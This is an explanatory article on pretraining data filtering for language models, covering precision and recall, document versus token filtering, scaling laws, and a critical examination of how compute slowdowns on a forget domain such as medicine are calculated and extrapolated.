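# How pretraining data filtering scales with model size and compute, and what a slowdown on a forget domain means

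## What is pretraining data filtering, and why does model size matter to it?

Pretraining data filtering means finding and removing text on a chosen subject before training a language model, so that the model has little or nothing to learn that subject from. Developers usually filter out subjects that could help someone do great harm, such as how to make biological weapons.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. A training program splits a huge body of text, the corpus, into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error slightly. A corpus can contain trillions of tokens, and models acquire most of their core knowledge from it (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open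 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). A model that predicts medical text well, for example, has learned a fair amount of medicine. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

Developers can also deal with a dangerous ability after pretraining, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running a second program that blocks certain inputs and outputs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) argues that these measures restrict the model's outputs but leave the ability intact, so a clever prompt or further training can still bring it out. Unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model to erase a subject, have a similar weakness, because fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on a few examples can quickly bring the subject back. The problem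 is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can switch off any external filter and retrain the model as they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Filtering avoids these problems by removing the data before the model can learn from it, but it has limits. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but much less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

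### From corpus to filtered model

The forget domain is the subject that the developer wants to filter out. The retain domain is everything on which the model should perform as well as an unfiltered one. The hardest part of the retain domain to protect is usually the part most closely related to the forget domain, such as ordinary biology when the forget domain is the biology of weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages. First, they had an existing language model extract a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and they flagged any document in the corpus that contained two or more of them. The other 91.58% of documents stayed in without further inspection. The second stage was a classifier, a small model that the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimated the probability that each flagged document contained the unwanted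 knowledge, and the team removed documents that scored above a fixed threshold and kept the rest. For the main body of text, the team was more cautious and removed every flagged document without using the classifier. One of its two filters used the classifier on the smaller body of text reserved for the last stage of pretraining.

A classifier must use little compute to score a whole corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared several classification methods. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a large commercial model, was the most accurate on their test documents, but it took too much compute to run over the entire corpus, so they used a far smaller model that did almost as well. At their chosen threshold, filtering lowered the pretrained model's accuracy on a set of questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%.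 Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance, with no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities.

The last step is to train a model from scratch on the remaining text. Researchers measure the filter's effect by comparing this model with a baseline trained the same way on unfiltered data. The comparison is only fair if both models train on equal amounts of text. Chen and colleagues therefore drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the text to match the baseline's 550 billion tokens.

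Many experiments use a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the forget domain and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. They could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable signs of dangerous abilities, but even fairly small models learn some medicine.

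### What a filter gets wrong

Precision and recall measure a filter's errors. Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the forget domain, and recall is the share of the forget domain that the filter flags. If a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 100 from the forget domain, and the filter flags 150 documents, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 90 out of 150, or 60%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The developer loses 60 harmless documents, and the model trains on the ten forget-domain documents that the filter missed.

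Now the developer lowers the threshold. The filter flags 300 documents, including 98 of the 100 it should remove. Recall rises to 98%, but precision drops to 33%, and 202 harmless documents are lost. With a given classifier, raising recall generally lowers precision, and vice versa. Except when studying the threshold's effect, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which weights the two equally. The F1 score is 0.72 for the first threshold here and 0.49 for the second. A developer who worries more about the model helping someone build a weapon than about gaps in its knowledge of biology would presumably favour recall. That can remove many harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 44% when its recall is 98%. At those rates, the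 filter removes about 125 harmless documents for every 98 it is right to remove.

Part of the difficulty is that a single document often mixes subjects. Rathi and Radford trained on a corpus of educational web pages. According to their classifier, only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Document filtering, which drops every document that a classifier assigns to the forget domain, works poorly on such a corpus. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering therefore removed as many non-medical tokens as medical ones, and it left scattered medical sentences in the unflagged documents.

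Token filtering acts on individual tokens instead, and Rathi and Radford tried two forms of it. Suppose a travel article contains the phrase "insert the catheter" and the classifier flags those three words. Under loss masking, the phrase stays in the model's input and can help it predict the words that follow, but errors in predicting the phrase itself do not affect the parameters. Under removal, the developer also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the phrase never reaches the model. Loss masking keeps the sentence coherent, but it may let the model learn something about what medical words mean, because they still help it predict nearby words. Removal prevents this kind of learning but leaves gaps in the text.

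### Loss, compute and the scaling law

The most direct measure of how well a model has learned a subject is its loss on text about that subject. Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. If the probability were one in four, the loss would be about 1.39. A developer who filters wants the loss to stay high on the forget domain and close to the baseline's on the retain domain.

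Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A developer with a fixed compute budget can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Compute-optimal training, often called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 DeepMind model, divides the compute between the two to get the lowest loss, which takes roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At this ratio, the largest model that Rathi and Radford trained, with 1.8 billion parameters, needs about 36 billion tokens and 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Doubling the model's size also doubles the text, so it quadruples the compute. Comparing studies by parameter count alone can mislead, because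 some experiments use a different ratio. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 80 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

As compute grows, loss falls in a regular way, and the formula for its fall is a scaling law. In its simplest form it is

loss = A × compute^(−α),

where A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11%, and the next factor of ten would lower it by 11% again. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

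log(loss) = log(A) − α × log(compute),

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why researchers plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. A steeper line means that the models gain more from each multiplication of compute.

To study filtering, researchers draw one such line for the baseline models and another for the filtered models, with loss on the forget domain on the vertical axis. If the filter works, the filtered models' line lies above the baseline's, and the vertical gap at a given compute is the extra loss that filtering causes. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by the compute at which the baseline reaches the same loss. This ratio is the same at every scale if the lines are parallel, and it grows with scale if the filtered models' line is flatter.

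### Small tests, large models

Developers of the most capable models already filter their pretraining data, and Shilov and colleagues describe the practice as increasingly common. But O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none of these developers had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The public evidence comes from much smaller models. Rathi and Radford's main series ranges from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues' ranges from 50 million to 5 billion. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size and left scaling trends to future work.

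A filter's flaws may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, as Casper and colleagues point out, and fixing them may require retraining the whole model. Developers therefore have to choose a filter based on results from small models and trust that it will also work for a large one. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and there are reasonable arguments for opposite expectations.

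The pessimistic view starts from the forget-domain text that the filter misses. Larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example, so Shilov and colleagues warn that even a small amount of mislabelled text could give them a dangerous ability. The amount of missed text also grows with model size. Suppose that 1% of the corpus belongs to the forget domain and the filter has a recall of 98%. A compute-optimal model of 1.8 billion parameters would then train on about 7 million tokens of missed text, and a model ten times as large on about 72 million. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, acquired basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy text, though the filters he studied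 were meant to select for text quality rather than remove a subject. A capable model might also infer some of the missing material from permitted text on related subjects.

The optimistic expectation is that the gap between the baseline and the filtered model on the forget domain will widen as compute grows. The baseline trains on all the text that the filter removed, and more compute gives it both more of that text and more parameters to learn from it. The filtered model has only the text that the filter missed and whatever carries over from neighbouring subjects. If these are a poor substitute, each increase in compute will help the baseline more. Roland and colleagues report such a widening across their range of model sizes, as do Rathi and Radford, whose 1.8-billion-parameter model shows a 7,000-fold compute slowdown under token removal.

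Both expectations could be correct, because a large filtered model may know more medicine than a small one and still fall further behind its own baseline. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and then less effective, once models are capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter missed. Measurements on models below that size would not show this reversal.

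## How is a compute slowdown on a forget domain calculated?

A filtered model with a compute slowdown of 11 predicts forget-domain text only as well as a baseline trained with one eleventh of the filtered model's compute. The measure converts a gap in loss into a gap in compute, which is easier to judge than the difference between a loss of 3.2 and a loss of 3.6.

### Matching the losses

In an appendix, Rathi and Radford plot their six baseline models' loss on medical text against compute on logarithmic axes and interpolate linearly between the points. The resulting line shows how much compute a baseline needs to reach a given loss.

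C_b is the compute at which the baseline's line reaches the same loss as a filtered model trained with compute C_f. C_b is smaller than C_f if filtering has raised the loss.

The appendix has C_b divided by C_f, which gives a fraction below one. The headline figure of 7,000 is the inverse of such a fraction (about 0.00014). If a stronger effect is to give a larger number, the formula has to be

compute slowdown = C_f ÷ C_b.

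Suppose the baseline's loss on medical text is 4.0 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 3.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and a filtered model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP has a loss of 3.6. The baseline's loss falls by a factor of 1.25 while compute grows by a factor of 100, so the scaling exponent α is log(1.25) ÷ log(100), or about 0.048. Reducing the baseline's loss from 4.0 to 3.6, a factor of 1.11, takes 1.11^(1/α), or about 8.8, times the compute. The baseline therefore reaches the filtered model's loss with about 8.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the slowdown is 10²⁰ ÷ (8.8 × 10¹⁸), or about 11.

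When the baseline's line is straight, there is a shortcut that uses only the two losses at equal compute:

compute slowdown = (filtered loss ÷ baseline loss)^(1/α).

Here the filtered model's loss is 3.6 ÷ 3.2 = 1.125 times the baseline's, and raising 1.125 to the power of 1/α gives 11 again. Because 1/α is large (about 21 in this example), a 1% error in the filtered model's loss changes the slowdown by about 23%. With this exponent, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a loss 54% above the baseline's.

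### The text used for the comparison

The slowdown depends on which text the researchers use to measure loss. Rathi and Radford took articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and had a language model discard the ones that were not medical. They then removed unrelated tokens from the remaining articles, using the labelling method they had developed for their filter.

Removing those tokens can make a large difference. Suppose half the tokens in a test text are ordinary words, which the filtered model predicts as well as the baseline does. In the example above, the filtered model's average loss would be 3.4 instead of 3.6, and the slowdown would drop from 11 to about 3.5, although the model would be no better at medicine. Slowdowns from two studies are hard to compare unless both used similar test text.

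Loss can also be high simply because the model never had to predict medical tokens during training and gives all of them very low probabilities, even where the context makes the next word obvious. Rathi and Radford concede that loss is "somewhat 'privileged'" by loss masking, which acts directly on the errors that loss measures, and they also tested their largest models with medical questions. Shilov and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in an experiment on bilingual stories by calibrating the losses. After training, but before measuring the loss, they fitted a correction that raises or lowers each token's score by a fixed amount in every context. A slowdown calculated from calibrated losses would probably be smaller.

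The baseline's line is also specific to one corpus. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that a scaling law applies only to the distribution of training text it was fitted to. Rathi and Radford chose educational web pages because, in early trials, even 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on more general web text did poorly on the relevant tests. Baselines trained on a corpus with less medicine would presumably learn the subject more slowly, so the same filter would have a smaller effect.

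### When no baseline is weak enough

In the example, a filtered model with a loss of 3.6 falls between the two measured baselines, at 4.0 and 3.2, so interpolation gives the matching baseline compute. If a better filter raised the loss to 4.4, the loss would be higher than that of any baseline in the series, and finding the match would require extrapolation. Extending the line below 10¹⁸ FLOP puts the match near 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the slowdown at about 700, assuming that smaller baselines would lie on the same line.

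The baseline losses might not follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. Even a perfect model could not predict every word of a text, so many scaling laws include a constant for the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Such a law is a curve on these axes, steeper at low compute and flatter at high compute. If the constant is 2.0, a curve through the same two baselines gives a slowdown of 13 for a loss of 3.6, close to the 11 from the straight line. For a loss of 4.8, well outside the measured range, the straight line gives about 4,300 and the curve about 2,100. If the true law bends in this way, extending the straight line to losses this high overstates the slowdown.

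The smallest baseline therefore limits how large a slowdown researchers can measure without extrapolating. The table shows this limit for each model size in Rathi and Radford's series, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters of the filtered model | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest slowdown within the measured range |
|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 113 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 |
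| 224 million | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 13 |
| 521 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 73 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 285 |
| 1.8 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 870 |

If filtering raises the smallest model's loss even slightly, the matching baseline is smaller than any in the series. For the largest model, the roughly 30-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford report for document filtering is well within the limit, but the 7,000-fold slowdown for token removal is about eight times the limit. The matching baseline for token removal would have used about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which at 20 tokens per parameter means a model with about 22 million parameters. The 7,000-fold figure therefore looks like an extrapolation. Their table of models lists one with 13 million parameters, which would bring the match within range if it had served as a baseline. However, they describe the main series as starting at 61 million and mention the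 smaller model only as the basis for a weak classifier.

There is another reason to doubt that the line continues straight. Every language model has a table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, and in a small model this table takes up most of the parameters. Judging by the dimensions that Rathi and Radford give and a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, it accounts for nearly three-quarters of their 61-million-parameter model and about a ninth of their largest one. In a 22-million-parameter model of the same proportions, it would take up over nine-tenths of the parameters, and only about three layers would be left to process the text. Such a model could easily do worse than the line predicts, and the true slowdown would then be below 7,000. Training one to find out would take about an eighth of the compute used for the smallest baseline.

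### Slowdown and catch-up ratio

A different number, the catch-up ratio, may matter to someone who wants to know how hard it is to make up for filtering. It is how many times more compute a filtered model would need to match a given baseline's loss if the developer kept training on filtered text and scaled up the model accordingly.

The slowdown and the catch-up ratio are both horizontal distances on the plot of loss against compute. The slowdown is the distance from a filtered model left, towards less compute, to the baseline models' line. The catch-up ratio is the distance from a baseline model right to the filtered models' line. The two distances are equal if the lines are parallel. If the filtered models' line is flatter, as Rathi and Radford found on medical text, the catch-up ratio is larger.

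The difference can be enormous. Suppose that at some compute the filtered model's loss is 1.5 times the baseline's, and that the scaling exponents are 0.10 for the baseline and 0.05 for the filtered models. The slowdown is 1.5^(1/0.10) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The catch-up ratio depends on the filtered models' exponent instead, and is 1.5^(1/0.05) = 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. For two straight lines and a filtered and a baseline model with the same compute, the general relation is

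catch-up ratio = slowdown^(baseline exponent ÷ filtered exponent).

Rathi and Radford's wording makes the two easy to confuse. The caption of their main chart refers to "the effective compute required to train a Transformer on filtered data" that matches a baseline's loss. (A Transformer is the standard design for language models.) Read literally, that is the catch-up ratio. But their main text and the formula in the appendix both describe the compute needed to reach the same loss on unfiltered data, so the 7,000 is a slowdown.

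The catch-up ratio, the factor by which compute on filtered text would have to increase for the 1.8-billion-parameter model to match its baseline, may therefore not be 7,000. If the filtered models' exponent were four-fifths of the baseline's, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a catch-up ratio of about 64,000. A catch-up ratio is also much harder to check. Confirming even a ratio of 7,000 would take a filtered training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the baseline run needed to confirm a slowdown of 7,000 takes 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

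### Where the measure comes from

Rathi and Radford credit the approach to two papers from 2025, though neither measures quite the same thing. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's weak areas catch up with its strong ones as compute grows. They trained 255 models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP and compared their losses on different kinds of text. On exam questions, for instance, models trained on one of the corpora had a loss of 3.16 in the humanities at the lowest compute, 29% higher than their loss of 2.45 in science and technology. At the highest compute, the losses were about 1.61 and 1.56, a difference of only 3%.

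A relative scaling law describes how such a ratio changes:

loss ratio = γ × compute^(Δβ),

where γ sets the initial gap and Δβ is the baseline's scaling exponent minus that of the case under comparison. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative, as with the humanities, and widens if it is positive. For filtering, the baseline is the unfiltered series, the other case is the filtered series, and both face the same medical text.

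This ratio compares losses at equal compute, whereas the slowdown compares amounts of compute at equal loss. The shortcut formula above converts the loss ratio into a slowdown by raising it to the power of 1/α. Held and colleagues' ratio needs no extrapolation within the range of the experiment, because there is a filtered model and a baseline at every size. Reporting both measures would show how much of a large slowdown comes from the measured gap in loss and how much from the conversion.

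Held and colleagues' law requires losses that follow nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes and a wide enough range of model sizes, and factors other than scale must cause little variation. They interpret a trend only when a statistical test supports its direction, and they regard the results as "empirical diagnostics" rather than fundamental laws. The slowdown depends on the same conditions, and converting losses into compute magnifies any error in the losses.

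Shilov and colleagues' measure is closer in form to a forget-domain slowdown because it compares compute at equal loss, but they apply it to the retain domain. Their method for removing knowledge makes training less efficient on everything else, and they measure this as a compute penalty, the extra compute needed to reach the same retain loss. They put the penalty at 6% for general knowledge. Developers want this penalty to be as small as possible, whereas they want a large slowdown on the forget domain.

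The idea of expressing performance as an equivalent quantity of some input is older. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) uses data as the input. The researchers took models pretrained on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss if trained on Python alone. They called this extra amount the effective data transferred. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it was about 300 million characters, or 1,000 times the fine-tuning data.

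Other researchers have used different inputs. Xiao, Cai and Zhao's *Densing law of LLMs* (2025), according to a summary by AIMultiple, defines a model's effective parameter count as the size a reference model would need to match its performance. Ruan's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses about 100 public models to argue that model families differ only in how efficiently they convert training compute into capabilities. A series of models trained on filtered data resembles a family that makes this conversion inefficiently on one subject.

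Hernandez and colleagues had a similar difficulty with extrapolation in 2021. They used their formula to estimate that pretraining on text would be worth 370 million characters of Python to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest at the time, with almost no Python to learn from. They called the analysis "relatively speculative" because it went two orders of magnitude beyond their largest models and five below their smallest datasets. The 7,000-fold slowdown requires a much shorter extrapolation, because its match is less than one order of magnitude below the smallest baseline.

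## Does a growing slowdown mean stronger suppression, and what would it mean for a frontier model?

A growing slowdown means filtered models fall further behind the baseline on the forget domain, but they may still be learning more about it. Whether they are depends on how fast the slowdown grows.

### What makes the slowdown grow

Suppose that both series of models follow straight lines on logarithmic axes, with a scaling exponent of a for the baseline and b for the filtered models. At compute C, their losses on the forget domain are

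baseline loss = A × C^(−a)

filtered loss = B × C^(−b).

A filtered model trained with compute C has the same loss as a baseline trained with some smaller amount, C_b, when

A × C_b^(−a) = B × C^(−b).

Solving for C_b gives (A ÷ B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a), and dividing C by this amount gives

slowdown = (B ÷ A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a).

The first factor is the same at every scale, while the second grows with compute when b is smaller than a, that is, when the filtered models' line is flatter than the baseline's. On logarithmic axes, the slowdown is a straight line with slope 1 − b/a, and we can tell from the slope whether the filtered models are still improving. The table shows what happens when compute rises a hundredfold, assuming a baseline exponent of 0.10.

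| Filtered exponent b | Slope of the slowdown | Change in the slowdown | Change in the filtered models' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | none | falls by 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 times as large | falls by 21% |
| 0 | 1 | 100 times as large | none |
| −0.01 | 1.1 | 158 times as large | rises by 5% |

With b at 0.05, the filtered models' loss drops by a fifth while the slowdown rises tenfold, so a larger slowdown does not mean that the larger model is worse at the subject. The baseline that matches the larger filtered model has ten times the compute, C_b, of the baseline that matches the smaller one. Filtered models stop improving only when the slope reaches 1, and they get worse as they grow only when it exceeds 1.

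### How close Rathi and Radford's models come to the limit

If filtered models learn nothing more about the forget domain as they grow, the slowdown rises in proportion to compute. Rathi and Radford's largest run used about 870 times the compute of their smallest, so the slowdown could have grown by a factor of at most about 870 across their series, unless the filtered models' loss on medical text went up.

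Document filtering stayed far below this limit. Its slowdown was around 30 for the largest model and presumably at least 1 for the smallest, since removing medical documents should not make a model better at medicine. The slowdown therefore grew at most about 30-fold, and if the lines are straight, b is at least half of a. The largest document-filtered model matches a baseline trained with 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which has about 330 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest matches, at best, a baseline with 61 million parameters. So the document-filtered models got considerably better at medical text as they grew, even as their slowdown increased.

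For token removal, the largest model's 7,000-fold slowdown is compatible with a wide range of exponents for the filtered models. Compute grew 870-fold across the series, so the filtered models improved with scale only if the smallest one already had a slowdown above about 8 (7,000 / 870). If its slowdown was 100, the filtered exponent b is about 0.37 times the baseline exponent a. If it was 1,000, b is about 0.71 times a. With a baseline exponent of 0.05, the baseline's loss would have fallen by 29% across the series, and the filtered models' loss by 12% if the smallest model's slowdown was 100 or 21% if it was 1,000. In their discussion, Rathi and Radford say only that the filtered models' exponents are smaller in magnitude than the baseline's. The estimates for the filtered models also depend on the 7,000 figure, which is uncertain because it lies beyond the range of the measured baselines.

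A slope above 1 could plausibly occur. A token-filtered model gives medical tokens low probabilities because it is never trained to predict them, and a larger model could learn to give them even lower probabilities. Its loss on medical text would then rise with scale, although it would not have lost any medical knowledge.

### Falling behind while improving

An experiment on protein language models shows both trends, in a test of ability as well as in loss. These models treat a protein as a text whose letters are amino acids, and they learn by filling in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a large protein database and others on the same database without viral proteins. They then had each model rank mutations by their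 effect on a protein and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered models' by 0.071. The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. The filtered models' gain was about 36% of the unfiltered models' gain (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), so they probably improved too. On non-viral proteins, both groups gained about 0.23.

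The experiment is limited evidence about scaling. The team trained each model only once, and all sizes saw the same set of about 315 billion tokens, whereas a compute-optimal series would give larger models more. The result also concerns proteins, where a filter can use a virus's taxonomic classification, a much cleaner label than any available for web text.

The effect of filtering varies widely within the forget domain. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the mean score on viral proteins by 0.124, but the drop was 0.342 for retroviruses and only 0.018 for the family that includes the influenza viruses. The two family figures come from six and nine sets of measurements, respectively, but Maiwald and colleagues found a related pattern in the loss, where filtering worsened the loss more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well. A filter can only remove what the baseline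 would have learned, so its measured effect grows as larger baselines learn more. Filtering can therefore have a large average effect on a subject and almost none on some part of it, which is a problem if that part is the dangerous one.

### Small gaps in loss, large slowdowns

The baseline exponent a also determines how large a slowdown a given loss gap implies, because the shortcut formula raises the ratio of the two losses to the power 1/a. The table applies the formula to three gaps.

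| Filtered loss above baseline | Slowdown if a = 0.05 | Slowdown if a = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 38 | 6 |
| 56% | about 7,000 | 85 |

The same gap in loss produces a larger slowdown on a subject that the baseline learns slowly. This makes it hard to use slowdowns to compare filters across subjects, since a slowdown can be large partly because extra compute does little for the baseline. At an exponent of 0.10, a 7,000-fold slowdown would require the filtered model's loss to be about 2.4 times the baseline's.

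Differences between slowdowns also look smaller when converted back into loss. Slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 differ by a factor of more than 200, but with the exponent a at 0.05, they correspond to losses 56% and 19% above the baseline's. Token removal still has a big advantage, but the increase in loss is about three times as large rather than 200. Similarly, Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. At this exponent, a tenfold change in the slowdown changes the loss by 12%.

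An error in the exponent matters as much as an error in the loss. If the true exponent were 0.055 instead of 0.05, a 56% gap would convert to a slowdown of about 3,200 times, less than half the slowdown at 0.05.

### What an irreducible loss would change

The straight lines used so far leave out the floor, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper on why learning systems improve at different rates, separates this floor from the rest of the loss. The floor includes random variation and whatever the system could never represent. The rest, which shrinks as a power of scale, comes from structure that the system could learn but has not learned yet. Wang's model is about architectures and training methods, so it applies to filtered data only by analogy, but it raises the question of whether filtered models have the same floor as the baseline.

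If they do, the floor cancels out when the two losses are set equal, and the formula for the slowdown's growth still holds. The exponents a and b then describe only the part of the loss above the floor. The slowdown can therefore grow even while the gap in loss shrinks. In the earlier example with a floor of 2.0, the baseline's loss at 10²⁰ FLOP is 3.2, and a filtered model with a loss of 3.6 has a slowdown of 13. By 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the baseline's loss is 2.4. If the filtered model's is now 2.7, the gap has narrowed from 0.4 to 0.3 and the ratio of the losses is unchanged, but the slowdown is about 155. Close to the floor, the baseline needs far more compute for each further improvement, so even a small gap in loss corresponds to a large slowdown.

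If the filtered models have a higher loss floor, filtering permanently limits what they can learn. Suppose their floor is 2.5 in the same example. The baseline reaches that loss at about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so no filtered model, however large, could do better than a baseline trained with that much compute. The slowdown would eventually grow in proportion to the filtered model's compute, because the matching baseline's compute would level off.

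A higher floor is plausible for arbitrary facts, because no model can work out a drug's side effects from text that never mentions the drug or anything related to it. It is less plausible for skills that consist largely of reasoning from general science, which the permitted text still teaches. Measurements on small models may not show whether the floor is higher because, as Wang points out, a real limit and a temporary delay in learning can look alike over a short range of scales.

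### Does loss stand for ability?

Rathi and Radford used only loss to show that the slowdown grows. They could compare models on medical questions only at 1.8 billion parameters, because smaller baselines answered too poorly to show any effect of filtering. At that size, both document filtering and token filtering brought the model close to chance on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Slowdowns of about 30-fold and 7,000-fold therefore produced nearly the same score, because a multiple-choice score cannot fall much below chance. On medical questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one, so the larger slowdown came with weaker ability on that test.

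A model can have high loss on a subject and still retain knowledge of it. Rathi and Radford applied an unlearning method called RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representation of a subject. The resulting model's loss on medical text was three times as high as under token removal. With a baseline exponent of 0.05, the formula would give a slowdown 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as large. But the loss dropped steeply after a few steps of fine-tuning on medical text, far faster than under token removal. The knowledge was evidently still in the model, and the loss mostly measured how well RMU had disrupted its use.

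The relation between loss and task performance is often irregular in ordinary models too. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance closely followed a straight line, once the loss was suitably transformed, on only 18 of them (39%). On the other tasks, performance was too noisy to show a clear line, had no trend, got worse as loss fell, changed direction, or jumped suddenly.

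To compare models trained on different corpora, researchers have to choose a common text on which to measure loss, and this choice can change which corpus looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two corpora on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. One appeared better when they measured loss on general web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code. This finding applies to filtering because a filtered model and its baseline are also trained on different corpora. Two models with the same loss on PubMed articles might therefore differ in how well they answer a patient's question.

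The 39% probably understates how well medical loss predicts medical ability. The tasks were mostly general, and the loss was measured on text with no special connection to them, whereas Rathi and Radford measured loss on text from the forget domain itself. Lourie and colleagues also cite several studies in which models with equal pretraining loss tended to perform equally well, whatever their size. The protein experiment is also encouraging, because filtering had a growing effect on loss, on the ranking of mutations, and on a test of whether the models' internal representations reveal which parts of a protein touch. But Maiwald and colleagues found a significant effect on loss at every size, and on the ranking of mutations only at 650 million parameters and above.

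Abilities that appear suddenly are the hardest case. Suppose that a model acquires a dangerous skill once its loss on the forget domain drops to 2.7. At a certain compute, the baseline has a loss of 3.0 and a scaling exponent of 0.10, while the filtered model has a loss of 3.6 and an exponent of 0.05. The baseline then needs 2.9 times that compute to acquire the skill, and the filtered model needs 315 times. Anyone who tested models between these two points would conclude that filtering had removed the skill entirely. By the time the filtered model acquired the skill, the slowdown would have risen from 6 to 110, its highest value so far.

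In Wang's formula, the scale at which a system reaches a given loss depends on its exponent, its coefficient (the A or B above) and its floor. If the filtered models' floor were above 2.7, they would not reach the threshold, or gain the skill, at any scale.

### A frontier-sized run

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Suppose a developer trains one on filtered data with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a round number chosen for illustration. This is about 1.3 million times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest run, so their slowdowns are not a forecast for this model, but they can illustrate what a slowdown of a given size would mean.

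The table lists the matching baseline for three slowdowns. The first two assume the ratio found at 1.8 billion parameters holds at the larger scale. The third assumes document filtering's slowdown keeps growing with the square root of compute, which is the fastest growth compatible with its figure of 30 if the lines are straight. The last column assumes frontier models' compute grows fivefold each year.

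| Slowdown | Compute of the matching baseline (FLOP) | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Years behind unfiltered frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 370 billion | 2.1 |
| 7,000 | 7.1 × 10²² | 24 billion | 5.5 |
| 34,000 | 1.5 × 10²² | 11 billion | 6.5 |

A slowdown of 7,000 would leave this model with the medical knowledge of an unfiltered model trained with about three times the compute that O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Whether that is safe depends on the subject. A developer could get some idea by training an unfiltered model with that much compute, or finding an existing one, and testing whether it is dangerous. If it is, a slowdown of 7,000 is not enough.

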